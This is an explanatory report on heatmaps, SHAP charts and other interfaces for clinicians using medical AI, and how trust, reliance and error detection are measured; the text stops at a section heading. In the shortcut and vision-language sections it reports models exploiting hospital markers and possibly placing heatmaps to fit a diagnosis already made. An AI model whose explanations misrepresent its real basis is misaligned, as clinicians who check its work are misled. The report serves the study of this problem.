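# Data visualisation and human-AI interfaces for trust and understanding in biomedical machine learning

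## What these interfaces show, and how trust and error detection are measured

A human-AI interface is the screen and controls through which a person sees, checks and acts on the output of a machine-learning model. In medicine and biology, that person is usually an expert who could reach a judgement without the model, such as a radiologist, a pathologist examining tissue under a microscope, or a laboratory researcher sorting cells into types. The models are often right but sometimes wrong, so the expert has to judge whether each output is correct from what is on the screen and what they already know.

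An interface might show a chest radiograph with the word "pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung), the number 0.87, and a patch of red fading to yellow over the top of one lung. The word is the model's prediction. The number is its confidence, which most readers will take for a probability. They can safely do so only if the score is calibrated, so that about 87 of every 100 radiographs with a score of 0.87 have a pneumothorax. The coloured patch is a heatmap, which marks the pixels that contributed most to the prediction according to a separate calculation on the model. It does not outline the diseased area, although it looks as if it does. Even when a radiograph has no pneumothorax, the heatmap can mark exactly where one would be.

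The same interface elements support different tasks. A clinician decides about one patient, often within minutes. A pathologist searches a very large image for a small region that matters. A laboratory researcher may compare thousands of cells at once to find a pattern worth testing in an experiment. A wrong output in the laboratory wastes reagents and weeks of work, while on the ward it could lead to an unnecessary chest drain for a patient.

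Programs have explained their advice to doctors since the 1970s, when MYCIN, an expert system from Stanford, recommended antibiotics by chaining several hundred if-then rules. A physician could type WHY or HOW to see the rules that had produced a question or conclusion. The first commercial system for computer-aided mammography, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 1998, marked suspicious spots without giving reasons. Radiologists had to dismiss most of the marks as false alarms, and large American studies later found that such systems did not make screening more accurate. In the 2000s, researchers in visual analytics, which links interactive graphics to computation, built tools for exploring large data sets. Deep neural networks then overtook older methods on images, but nobody could tell from their millions of weights why they made a prediction. Explainable AI developed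 in response, as a family of methods that reconstruct some account of a prediction after the fact. Its most familiar product in medicine is the heatmap.

### What designers put on the screen

*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest catalogue of these interfaces. The reviewers searched journals and conferences in human-computer interaction, visualisation and related fields for 2015 to 2024. They found 2,168 papers and kept 43 that proposed an interface for health professionals and gave reasons for its design. Of these, 29 covered clinical diagnosis, eight diagnosis from tissue, eight treatment planning and four risk screening, with a few covering more than one task. The reviewers identified 15 kinds of information in the papers, which they call information entities. The table lists all 15, using the radiograph as the example where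 it fits.

| Group | What an interface can show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The patient's own data; statistics of the same data in comparable patients | The radiograph and the oxygen saturation; the usual saturation in similar patients |
| Output | The prediction; the model's confidence; predictions or real outcomes across comparable patients; the model's measured performance | "Pneumothorax"; 0.87; how common such a high score is; the share of known cases that the model finds |
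| Explanation | Attributions for this prediction; earlier cases; the importance of each input across all patients; partial dependence | The heatmap; a normal radiograph for comparison |
| External knowledge | Reference ranges; published literature | The normal range for a blood test |
| Metadata | Facts about the task, the data set and the model | The hospitals that supplied the training images |

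An attribution is a score for how much one input, such as a pixel, laboratory value or DNA base, contributed to a single prediction. A heatmap shows these scores as colours. A partial dependence curve shows how the prediction changes as one input varies and the others stay fixed, for instance the predicted risk of sepsis at each level of blood lactate.

Sheng and colleagues also describe 12 design patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring design problems. Six concern interaction, including one that delays the prediction. The other six concern layout, and nearly all of them place an unfamiliar number next to something to compare it with. For example, a predicted probability that a patient will drop out of treatment means little by itself. In one of the reviewed systems, Jacobs and colleagues laid the patient's value over a histogram of predictions for comparable patients, so a clinician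 could see at once whether it was high. Krause and colleagues put a bar chart of patient numbers beneath a partial dependence curve. Where the bars are short, the curve is based on few patients, which gives the reader a reason to doubt it. Other systems draw a patient's past and forecast risk in one continuous chart, or shade the parts of a trend that fall outside the normal range.

The reviewers showed the designs to 12 health professionals. Two thought the heatmap's colours could be hard to tell apart from the image underneath, which is a reason to let users turn the heatmap off. Four pointed out that a badly chosen comparison group would bias the interpretation of a patient's case. Two nephrologists with 30 and 20 years of practice doubted that colleagues without some knowledge of machine learning could interpret a partial dependence plot.

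This catalogue records what designers have built and why, and treats the 43 papers as examples of best practice. It does not assess whether a given pattern made diagnoses more accurate, and it notes that some of the justifications came from the designers' own point of view. It also excludes tools for patients, AI developers and biomedical researchers, on the grounds that their aims are too different. Experiments are needed to show whether a clinician does better with a heatmap than without one, and they must define "better".

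### Trust, reliance and error detection

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people how much they trust a system. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what a person does with the system's advice. People may rely on a system more or less than their stated trust suggests. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a mixed-methods study of acute care, a nurse who said "I only trust AI 50%" also reported still going through the reasoning unaided. A colleague who gave the same rating might check nothing on a busy night.

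Overreliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, is one cause of overreliance. A radiologist who studies a film for five minutes and makes the same mistake as the model did not fail to check, and might have made that mistake without the model. Error detection is recognising that a particular output is wrong.

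To separate these in an experiment, a researcher needs to know, for each case, what the reader thought without the AI, what the AI's output was, and what the reader finally decided. The researcher can then get most of the information from two rates.

- The *correction rate* is the share of cases with the reader wrong and the AI right in which the reader switches to the right answer.
- The *resistance rate* is the share of cases with the reader right and the AI wrong in which the reader stands firm.

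An invented set of 100 cases shows how they combine.

| Before the advice | Cases | What the reader does | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader and AI both right | 55 | Keeps the answer | 55 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | Switches in 21 | 21 |
| Only the reader right | 10 | Stands firm in 6 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 5 | Stays wrong | 0 |

The reader alone scores 55 + 10 = 65, and the AI alone scores 55 + 30 = 85. With a correction rate of 70% and a resistance rate of 60%, the pair scores 55 + 21 + 6 = 82. With perfect reliance, the pair would be right whenever either the reader or the AI was right alone, and would score 95.

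So the AI helped the reader a great deal, and the hospital would still have done slightly better with the AI alone. The arithmetic behind this is general. Write *A* for the number of cases that only the AI has right, *R* for those that only the reader has right, *c* for the correction rate and *r* for the resistance rate. The pair beats the AI alone only if

*r* × *R* > (1 − *c*) × *A*,

that is, only if the reader rescues more of the AI's errors than he or she causes by refusing good advice. Here the reader rescues 6 and spoils 9. Raising the correction rate to 80% would bring the pair level with the AI, and so would raising the resistance rate to 90%.

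Neither the correction rate nor the resistance rate is very informative on its own. A reader who never changes an answer has a resistance rate of 100% without detecting any errors, while one who always accepts the AI's answer has a correction rate of 100%, a resistance rate of zero, and the same score as the AI, 85.

Many studies report only an acceptance rate, the share of disagreements in which the reader switches to the AI's answer. In the example, the reader accepted the AI's answer in 25 of the 40 cases where only one of them was right, making 21 good switches and 4 bad ones. Two other readers could have the same acceptance rate, 62.5%, but different results. One who switched only when the AI was right would finish with 90 correct answers, while one whose switches included all ten of the AI's errors would finish with 70.

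### The two rates in a study of ear disease

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports enough counts to try this on real readers. Three professors of otology, five senior residents and five junior residents each diagnosed 100 endoscope photographs of the ear. Three months later they diagnosed the same photographs in a new order, with the model's answer on the screen. The main choice was between chronic otitis media (which the researchers defined as a visible hole in the eardrum), otitis media with effusion (fluid behind the eardrum) and neither. The interface showed only the model's labels, with no confidence score or heatmap.

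The reader's first diagnosis differed from the model's in 499 of the 1,300 readings. Readers accepted the model's answer in 395 of these and rejected it in 104. In all, 384 initial errors became correct diagnoses and 46 correct diagnoses became errors, which raised accuracy from 64% to 90%. The model alone was again more accurate, at 95%.

Yi and colleagues do not report a correction rate or a resistance rate, but both can be estimated within a narrow range from their counts. The exact rates are unknown because, with three possible diagnoses, the reader and the model can give different wrong answers. The correction rate is about 85% (379 of roughly 445 readings), and the resistance rate is around 70% (between 28 of 41 and 33 of 46).

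Overreliance does not explain most of the 46 lost diagnoses. In 33 of them, the model's answer matched the reader's correct first answer, but the reader changed it anyway. The researchers attribute these losses to ordinary variation in a person's readings over three months, which seems right, because advice that supports an answer is an unlikely reason to drop it. The model's answer differed from the reader's in only the other 13. Some of the 384 corrections could also have causes other than the model, such as practice or memory, because every reader did the unaided session first. No group read the images twice without help, so the study can't show how many.

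The resistance rate is based on only five photographs, because the model was right on the other 95. On those five, the professors finished with the right diagnosis in 11 of 15 readings, the senior residents in at least 14 of 25, and the junior residents in at least 8 of 25. Overall accuracy with the AI was highest among the senior residents, at 93.8%, followed by the professors at 89.7% and the junior residents at 86.6%. The senior residents accepted 84% of the recommendations that contradicted them, compared with 66% for the professors, and deferring to a model that is so often right generally helps accuracy. The professors seem to have been better at catching the model's errors, which is the reason to have a human check, though five images are far too few to be sure. When the junior residents overruled the model, they were wrong in 40 of 48 cases.

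Even these numbers probably overstate how well everyone performed. The reference diagnosis was the one two otologists agreed on, and the researchers discarded every image on which the two disagreed, which would have been the difficult ones. The researchers also excluded ears with no abnormality, so the test could not measure how often the model's advice would lead a doctor to treat a healthy ear.

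### Why a trust questionnaire cannot stand in for this

Many researchers simply ask people whether they trust a system, which takes much less work than collecting two diagnoses per case. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) sorts the trust measures in its field into closed questions, open questions and observed behaviour. The closed questions range from "Do you trust the AI assistance?" to the statement "I trust the system as it provides interpretations of the results". Someone who trusts the system because it has usually been right would find the second hard to answer. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, a 2024 systematic review, describes an intensive care study that credited explanations with raising trust but did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured their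 trust.

Trust ratings can be high, and can rise, with no change in how often people are right, and better questionnaires would not solve this problem. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics worked with a system called AICare. The trust questionnaire included statements such as "I can trust the system", and the interviewers' list of questions included whether the clinicians' own judgement and the AI's prediction had ever been inconsistent. Neither answer shows who was right when they differed. A system that made clinicians more confident but no more accurate could score well on such a questionnaire, even though that effect is closer to a hazard than a benefit.

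Explanations, which designers most often add to raise trust ratings, do not raise them consistently. In the acute-care survey, 47% of respondents agreed that AI systems provide reliable and accurate insights, while 79% agreed that understanding how an AI generates its outputs increases trust. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) tested whether explanations increase trust in breast cancer diagnosis, using four versions of a decision aid that differed in how much they explained. None of the three later versions differed significantly from the first in rated trust, and the estimated effects included both increases and decreases. Trust did rise from the level participants had reported before using any version, whichever kind of explanation they got, so using the system may have raised trust more than the explanations did. *Can AI Help Explain AI?*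 (2026) found a small effect when 128 participants rated charts that explain an AI model, with and without an added explanation from a language model. The added text raised perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01 on a five-point scale and perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96. Both measures are ratings, so they do not show whether participants read the charts correctly.

The research as a whole leans towards measuring attitudes, which is easier than measuring behaviour. Of 57 studies in the scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), 28 reported higher trust, confidence or willingness to adopt a system, and 11 reported a favourable change in behaviour. The behavioural results are also less reassuring than they seem, because the review counts higher acceptance rates, fewer overrides and fewer second opinions as favourable, along with appropriate reliance. An override count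 does not distinguish users who accept correct AI advice from those who over-rely on the AI when it is wrong.

Some recent experiments record behaviour against a known right answer, but what they can measure depends on their design. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study whose participants were mostly nurses, each participant read 21 fictional cases with a language model's diagnosis and recommendation, accepted or rejected the recommendation, and then rated their trust. The researchers had decided in advance which recommendations were correct, so acceptance rates can be calculated separately for good and bad advice and compared directly with the trust ratings. A correction rate cannot be calculated, because participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own and their unaided answers are unknown.

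*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) has a similar gap, because its matrix leaves out the physician's unaided answer. The researchers ranked physicians' reliance on a model's output from 1 to 3, counted rank 1 as trust and the rest as distrust, and crossed this with whether the model was correct. For a version of OpenAI's o3 that could use tools, they report over-reliance of 23.9% (49 cases) and aversion of 4.6% (5 cases). These percentages must have different denominators, since 49 is 23.9% of 205 and 5 is 4.6% of about 109, so they do not show that over-reliance was five times as common. In some of the 49 cases, the physician might have got the answer wrong without any help, so the AI would have done no harm, but the matrix still counts them as over-reliance.

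Even an experiment that gets all of this right needs enough wrong advice to estimate the resistance rate, and a good model produces very little, as the five ear photographs show. Researchers can plant errors or choose cases on which the model is known to fail. Participants then meet wrong advice far more often than they would at work, and a reader who has caught three AI errors in an hour is likely to be warier than one who has seen a single error in a month. Resistance rates from such experiments may therefore be higher than they would be in a hospital.

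## Heatmaps and feature contributions: how they are computed and whether they reveal errors

A heatmap could help a clinician catch an occasional wrong prediction. If a model predicts pneumonia and the heatmap's red patch lies over a pacemaker, the clinician has a reason to distrust the prediction. This works only if the colours reflect what the model used, and if heatmaps for wrong predictions look different from those for correct ones. Researchers have tested both conditions, but their results are easier to follow after an explanation of how software computes the colours.

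### Grad-CAM: from a score to a coloured patch

Heatmaps for medical images usually come from Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017. They designed it for convolutional networks, which pass an image through many layers of small filters. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained such a network to read chest radiographs. Its last block of filters turns a 320 × 320 pixel image into 1,024 coarse 10 × 10 grids, called feature maps. One feature map might have high values wherever the image contains a thin bright line, though many match nothing a radiologist could name. The network combines all 1,024 maps into one score for each finding, such as pneumothorax.

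1. Run the radiograph through the network, and keep the feature maps and the pneumothorax score.
2. At each position of each feature map, compute the gradient, which is how fast the score would rise if the value there rose slightly. Average the gradients over all positions of the feature map. This average is the feature map's weight.
3. At each position, multiply the value of every feature map by its weight and add up the results.
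4. Replace negative totals with zero.
5. Enlarge the 10 × 10 grid to the size of the radiograph, blending between neighbouring positions, and colour it.

In symbols, let *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*) be the value of feature map *k* at position (*u*, *v*), *z* the score for the finding, and *H* and *W* the height and width of the grid. The weight and the heatmap are

*α*ₖ = (1 / *HW*) Σᵤᵥ ∂*z* / ∂*A*ₖ(*u*, *v*)

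*L*(*u*, *v*) = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*)).

Suppose a network has only two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.3. A position where their values are 4 and 2 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.4 and appears in colour. A position where their values are 1 and 3 gets −0.4, which step 4 sets to zero.

Each position in the 10 × 10 grid represents a square of 32 × 32 pixels, so the map can't trace the thin edge of a collapsed lung. Its smooth outline comes from the blending in step 5. Step 4 also discards evidence against the finding, so the map looks the same whether or not other parts of the image lowered the score.

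Chapagai and colleagues point out that the map also cannot be used as an independent check on whether the score is right. Their convolutional network, like many image classifiers, averages each feature map and then takes a weighted sum. In such a network, the totals from step 3 add up to the score itself, apart from a constant and a scaling factor, so the map shows where in the image the score came from.

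### SHAP: a prediction as a sum

Many clinical models take a list of values, such as age, blood pressure and lactate, instead of an image. A common attribution method for these is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP writes one prediction as a sum. It starts from a baseline, the model's average output over a reference group of patients, and adds one contribution for each input:

prediction = baseline + *φ*₁ + *φ*₂ + … + *φ*ₙ.

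For a model that predicts a risk, the sum is usually in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability. The example below uses an invented patient.

| | Contribution | Running total (log-odds) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −2.2 | 10% |
| Lactate | +1.0 | −1.2 | 23% |
| Age | +0.4 | −0.8 | 31% |
| Blood pressure | −0.2 | −1.0 | 27% |

In this order, lactate appears to add 13 percentage points. If it came last, it would raise the risk from 12% to 27%, or 15 points. Its contribution is 1.0 in log-odds either way, which is why the sum uses log-odds, though few clinicians think in log-odds.

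SHAP computes contributions using a method that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a payoff among players. The patient's values are added one at a time, and each changes the prediction by an amount that can depend on which values are already included. A value's contribution is the average change it makes across all possible orders. For example, high lactate might count for more in older patients, adding 0.8 to the prediction before age is included and 1.2 afterwards. Lactate comes before age in half of the orders, so its contribution is 1.0. Age adds 0.2 before lactate and 0.6 after it, which averages to 0.4. The two contributions sum to 1.4, the total that lactate and age add in either order.

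The calculation requires predictions with some inputs missing, which most models can't make. The software usually fills the gaps with values from the reference patients, so the contributions for the same patient depend on the reference group. With 20 inputs there are over a million combinations of known and unknown values, so most implementations estimate the averages from a sample. The contributions describe the model, not the disease, so a contribution of +1.0 for lactate does not mean that lowering the lactate would lower the patient's risk.

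SHAP also works on images, with patches in place of laboratory values. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) divided each image into patches, covered different combinations of them, and calculated each patch's contribution from the changes in the model's output. LIME, a related method, also covers patches and then fits a simple linear model to the outputs.

### How the drawing changes what a viewer sees

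Software usually draws SHAP contributions as a row of bars that starts at the baseline and ends at the prediction, with red for inputs that raise the risk and blue for those that lower it. The chart may show only the largest contributions and combine the rest into one bar. If that bar is small, a viewer can't tell whether the other inputs mattered little or had large contributions that cancelled out.

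Software often stretches a heatmap's colours so that the strongest position in each image appears in full red, however weak it is. A radiograph with a pneumothorax score of 0.05 can then show as vivid a patch as a radiograph with a score of 0.95. A fixed colour scale for all patients would avoid this but leave many maps almost blank.

A threshold has a similar effect. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied attention maps from MedGemma, Google's medical vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in text. These maps show the weights with which the model combines information from different patches of the image. They averaged the weights over the model's middle layers, enlarged the resulting 16 × 16 grid to the size of the radiograph, and kept the highest tenth of the values. About a tenth of every radiograph is therefore highlighted, even if the lungs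 are healthy. If a nodule covers 1% of the image, at least nine-tenths of the highlighted area lies outside it, even when the map highlights the whole nodule.

The choice of attribution method matters at least as much as how the heatmap is drawn. Chapagai and colleagues applied several methods to the same predictions of their convolutional network and measured how much each map concentrated on the chest. Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed fairly well, but LIME agreed only weakly with either. A clinician normally sees only one map, and so cannot tell that another method would have coloured different areas.

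### Finding shortcuts in X-ray models

Heatmaps owe much of their reputation to a discovery about models trained during the Covid-19 pandemic to recognise the disease on chest radiographs, often with impressive results. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined such models with saliency maps and with generative networks, which altered the radiographs to bring out the features that separated the classes. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) recount in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* that some of the models relied on laterality markers, such as the letter "R" beside the patient's right side, and on how the patient was positioned. Such a shortcut works only while the marker or position correlates with the disease. If most of the Covid-19 images come from one hospital and most of the others from elsewhere, a letter in that hospital's typeface predicts the disease very well in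 those images but is useless anywhere else.

This was a success for developers, who can look through hundreds of maps, notice colour repeatedly appearing in the same corner, and alter the images to test whether that corner matters. A clinician sees one map for one patient, which is not enough to spot such a pattern. Some shortcuts also have no specific location for a heatmap to mark. Sourget and colleagues could predict five chest conditions better than chance from the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, without any image. A network may pick up the same facts from the whole radiograph, and no single red patch would reveal this.

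Sourget and colleagues tested for shortcuts more directly by training networks on images from PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest radiographs, with a black rectangle over the lungs. The networks still detected pneumonia with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Networks trained on whole radiographs did better on images without lungs than on images that showed only the lungs. Signs of disease can extend beyond the lungs, which may explain part of these results, but the researchers think that the models relied on shortcuts. In photographs of the retina, by contrast, covering the optic disc reduced glaucoma detection to near chance, which is what should happen when the relevant region is hidden.

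Sometimes a single heatmap gives a visible warning of a possible error. *Cross-modal triage network* (2026) had experts grade 116 heatmaps from a model that sorts chest radiographs by urgency. They judged 54% acceptable, but 27% missed the disease, mostly because they highlighted pacemaker leads and other hardware. A map that misses the disease is a good reason to check the prediction, although the prediction may still be right.

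### Tests that some maps failed

If a heatmap shows what a model has learned, then erasing what the model has learned should change the heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2018 by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the output end, and recomputing the maps. Some maps barely changed, so they must depend mainly on the image, for instance on its edges and bright areas. A radiograph has plenty of both around the ribs and the heart, so such a map can look anatomically sensible even when the network's weights are random.

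Grad-CAM passed when Chapagai and colleagues repeated the test on 200 radiographs. After they randomised only the last layer, the correlation between the old and new maps was 0.03 for their convolutional network and −0.13 for a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts the image into patches. Passing shows that the map depends on the trained model, but this is a weak test because a model that has learned a shortcut would also pass.

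Another test compares the area a heatmap highlights with the area a radiologist would mark. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues ran this test on seven saliency methods for ten common findings on chest radiographs. All seven did consistently worse than radiologists, as Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'*. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the study, said the maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". Some clinical practices were already using them for quality assurance, according to Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time*.

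Heatmaps that agree poorly with a radiologist might still reveal errors, because even an imprecise map could look odd whenever the model is wrong.

### Whether the map reveals an error at a new hospital

Chapagai and colleagues tested this directly in a preprint, the most thorough study of the question so far. They trained the convolutional network and the transformer on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested both on 25,554 other radiographs from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions, covering up to 12 findings per radiograph. The researchers counted each decision that a finding was present as a flag. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the model and the site, so there were plenty of errors to detect.

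The first test compared the heatmaps with radiologists' outlines of 520 findings at Stanford. The strongest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, marked one inside the outline 88.8% of the time. The results varied widely by finding. The strongest point of the convolutional network's map fell on an enlarged heart in 96% of cases at the NIH, but on thickening of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, in only 5% of cases in Hanoi.

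To test error detection on every decision, the researchers needed a score that did not require a radiologist's outline. They chose anatomical enrichment:

*E* = (share of the attribution that lies in the chest region) / (share of the image that the chest region covers).

A separate program identifies the chest region by outlining the lungs and heart. If the region covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the attribution, *E* is 90/60, or 1.5. A map spread evenly over the whole image has an *E* of 1, and one that concentrates on a letter in the corner has an *E* below 1. Dividing by the area matters because the chest fills more of the image at some hospitals than at others.

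If plausible maps accompany correct predictions, correct flags should have higher enrichment than wrong ones. The researchers measured this with another AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen correct flag scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. For comparison, they used the decision margin, or how far the model's output lies beyond the threshold for raising a flag. They also combined the margin with a second measure of confidence (whether the model gave similar outputs for a radiograph and its mirror image) and checked whether adding enrichment improved the combination.

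| AUC for telling correct flags from wrong ones | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment, convolutional network | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Enrichment, transformer | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| Decision margin, convolutional network | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Change from adding enrichment, convolutional network | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |
| Change from adding enrichment, transformer | +0.000 | +0.005 | +0.002 |

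At the NIH, enrichment was close to chance for both models. The margin did better, at 0.646 for the convolutional network and 0.660 for the transformer, though neither figure is high. Adding the map to the two measures of confidence raised the AUC by at most 0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site.

In Hanoi, adding enrichment made error detection worse for the convolutional network. The researchers had fitted the combined score on NIH patients, where predictions whose maps concentrated more on the chest were slightly more often wrong, after accounting for confidence. In Hanoi, such predictions were more often right, so the score used enrichment in the wrong direction. SHAP and LIME maps shifted in the same way as Grad-CAM maps, so the reversal was not specific to one method. It did not occur with the transformer.

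Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings, since within a single finding, enrichment separated correct flags from wrong ones at close to chance level at both the NIH and Hanoi. An enlarged heart, for example, may produce a more concentrated map than a diffuse shadow does. If the flags for enlarged hearts are mostly right at one hospital and mostly wrong at another, concentrated maps will tend to accompany correct flags at the first and wrong flags at the second. The NIH labels may also contribute, because software extracted them from written reports and some of the flags counted as wrong were probably correct. Whatever the cause, a hospital could not know in advance whether concentrated maps would go with correct or wrong flags. Even when the researchers refitted the score on the Hanoi cases, enrichment did not improve the detection of wrong flags.

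In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest margin reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3%. At the NIH, choosing by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

A confident false alarm can have a plausible heatmap because the strong evidence behind it usually comes from something in the chest, such as a skin fold that resembles the edge of a collapsed lung. The attribution then lies on the chest, as it would for a real pneumothorax.

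The main reason to be cautious about this result is that enrichment is a crude summary of a map. A map centred on the wrong lung has the same enrichment as one centred on the correct lung, though a radiologist would notice the difference immediately. The study had no human viewers, so it can't show how often they would catch an error that the score missed.

But the pointing results suggest that checking the map's location more closely would also mislead readers. Among findings that radiologists had outlined and the model had correctly flagged, the Stanford researchers found that the map's strongest point missed the outline in 31% of cases for the convolutional network and 85% for the transformer. A reader who took a misplaced peak as a sign of error would have rejected many correct flags, which is underreliance. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of a commercial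 system, reports an accuracy of 90.2% on a set of chest radiographs, but the attention maps hit the marked area in only 61.2% of cases. If both figures cover the same images, at least 29% of the answers were correct but had a misplaced map.

An interface that draws heatmaps only for flagged findings shows nothing when the model misses one. In a severe example from Chapagai and colleagues, the convolutional network detected 42% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but under 1% at Stanford with the same threshold. It still ranked patients with oedema above those without it reasonably well, so a new threshold would have recovered many of the cases. Enrichment helped to identify missed findings at the two outside sites, but only after the researchers refitted the score with labelled cases from each. They think a hospital with such cases should use them to reset the thresholds instead.

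### Average anatomy in the maps of vision-language models

The models in that study were classifiers, which score each finding on a fixed list. Developers are now building vision-language models that answer questions about a radiograph or draft the whole report. These models can also produce heatmaps, often from their attention weights.

A team at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad audited four models in 2026: MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and the general-purpose LLaVA-1.5. All four are small by current standards, and LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023. The team compared the models' heatmaps with radiologists' markings on three public data sets and an extra set of patients with pneumothorax. MAIRA-2's heatmaps overlapped most with the markings, followed by MedGemma's.

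The team also compared the models' maps with templates of where each finding lies on average, a check that most such studies lack. They built the templates from the radiologists' markings, with no information from the patient's own image. On typical cases, the maps were no more accurate than the templates, according to *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Only the cases with a finding in an unusual place showed that MAIRA-2 and MedGemma were locating it in the image itself.

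Fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), for instance, normally collects at the bottom of the chest. A model that marked the bottom of the chest for every patient would score well on most real effusions, but its map would look just as convincing for a patient with no fluid. The map would show clinicians only where effusions usually are, which they already know.

The models located findings less well when the team removed diagnostic information, The New Indian Express reported in *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see*. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, suggested that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. If so, the heatmap for a wrong diagnosis would highlight the area where signs of that condition would be expected.

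Other work fits this pattern. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to state where findings were. It did well on those with a fixed anatomical location and poorly on those that can appear anywhere. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026), the maps for a small nodule covered much of the lung for every model compared. The maps are therefore least helpful for small lesions in unpredictable places, which are the ones a tired reader is most likely to miss.

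An attention map also doesn't show whether the model needed the image at all. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) argues that the direct test is to alter the radiograph and see whether the answer changes, and applies this test to nine systems. This is the same idea as covering the lungs with a black rectangle.

The Hyderabad team also showed heatmaps from 124 cases to two radiologists. The radiologists preferred MedGemma's maps to MAIRA-2's, although MAIRA-2's overlapped better with the marked areas. The researchers think broader maps may suit radiologists because they also examine the tissue around a lesion to judge how far the disease extends. Two readers are too few to establish a general preference, but a designer who relied on their preference would have chosen the model with the less accurate maps.

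## What clinicians do when they see a heatmap beside right and wrong advice

Researchers have tested whether heatmaps help clinicians catch a model's errors by showing clinicians right and wrong AI advice, with and without an explanation. Most of the apparent conflict between the studies' conclusions disappears when cases are separated by whether the AI was right.

### Wrong advice without an explanation

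In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which grades how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed a newly developed AI had produced, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of correct ratings by the radiologists' level of experience.

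| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With a correct suggestion, the three groups did about equally well. With a wrong one, even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms. The two columns describe different images, so the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to begin with, though that is unlikely to explain a drop of 60 points.

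In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers judged the same 20 brain scans with and without the AI's marks. Some marks were false alarms on harmless variants, such as a funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false alarms unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false mark on the screen. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

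Experience has not always protected readers. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of older computer-aided mammography. The software helped the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue find 1.6 percentage points more of the cancers, but it made the six best readers find 14.5 points fewer. In a separate study, Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by people and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the clinicians less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

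### A heatmap that showed the wrong reason

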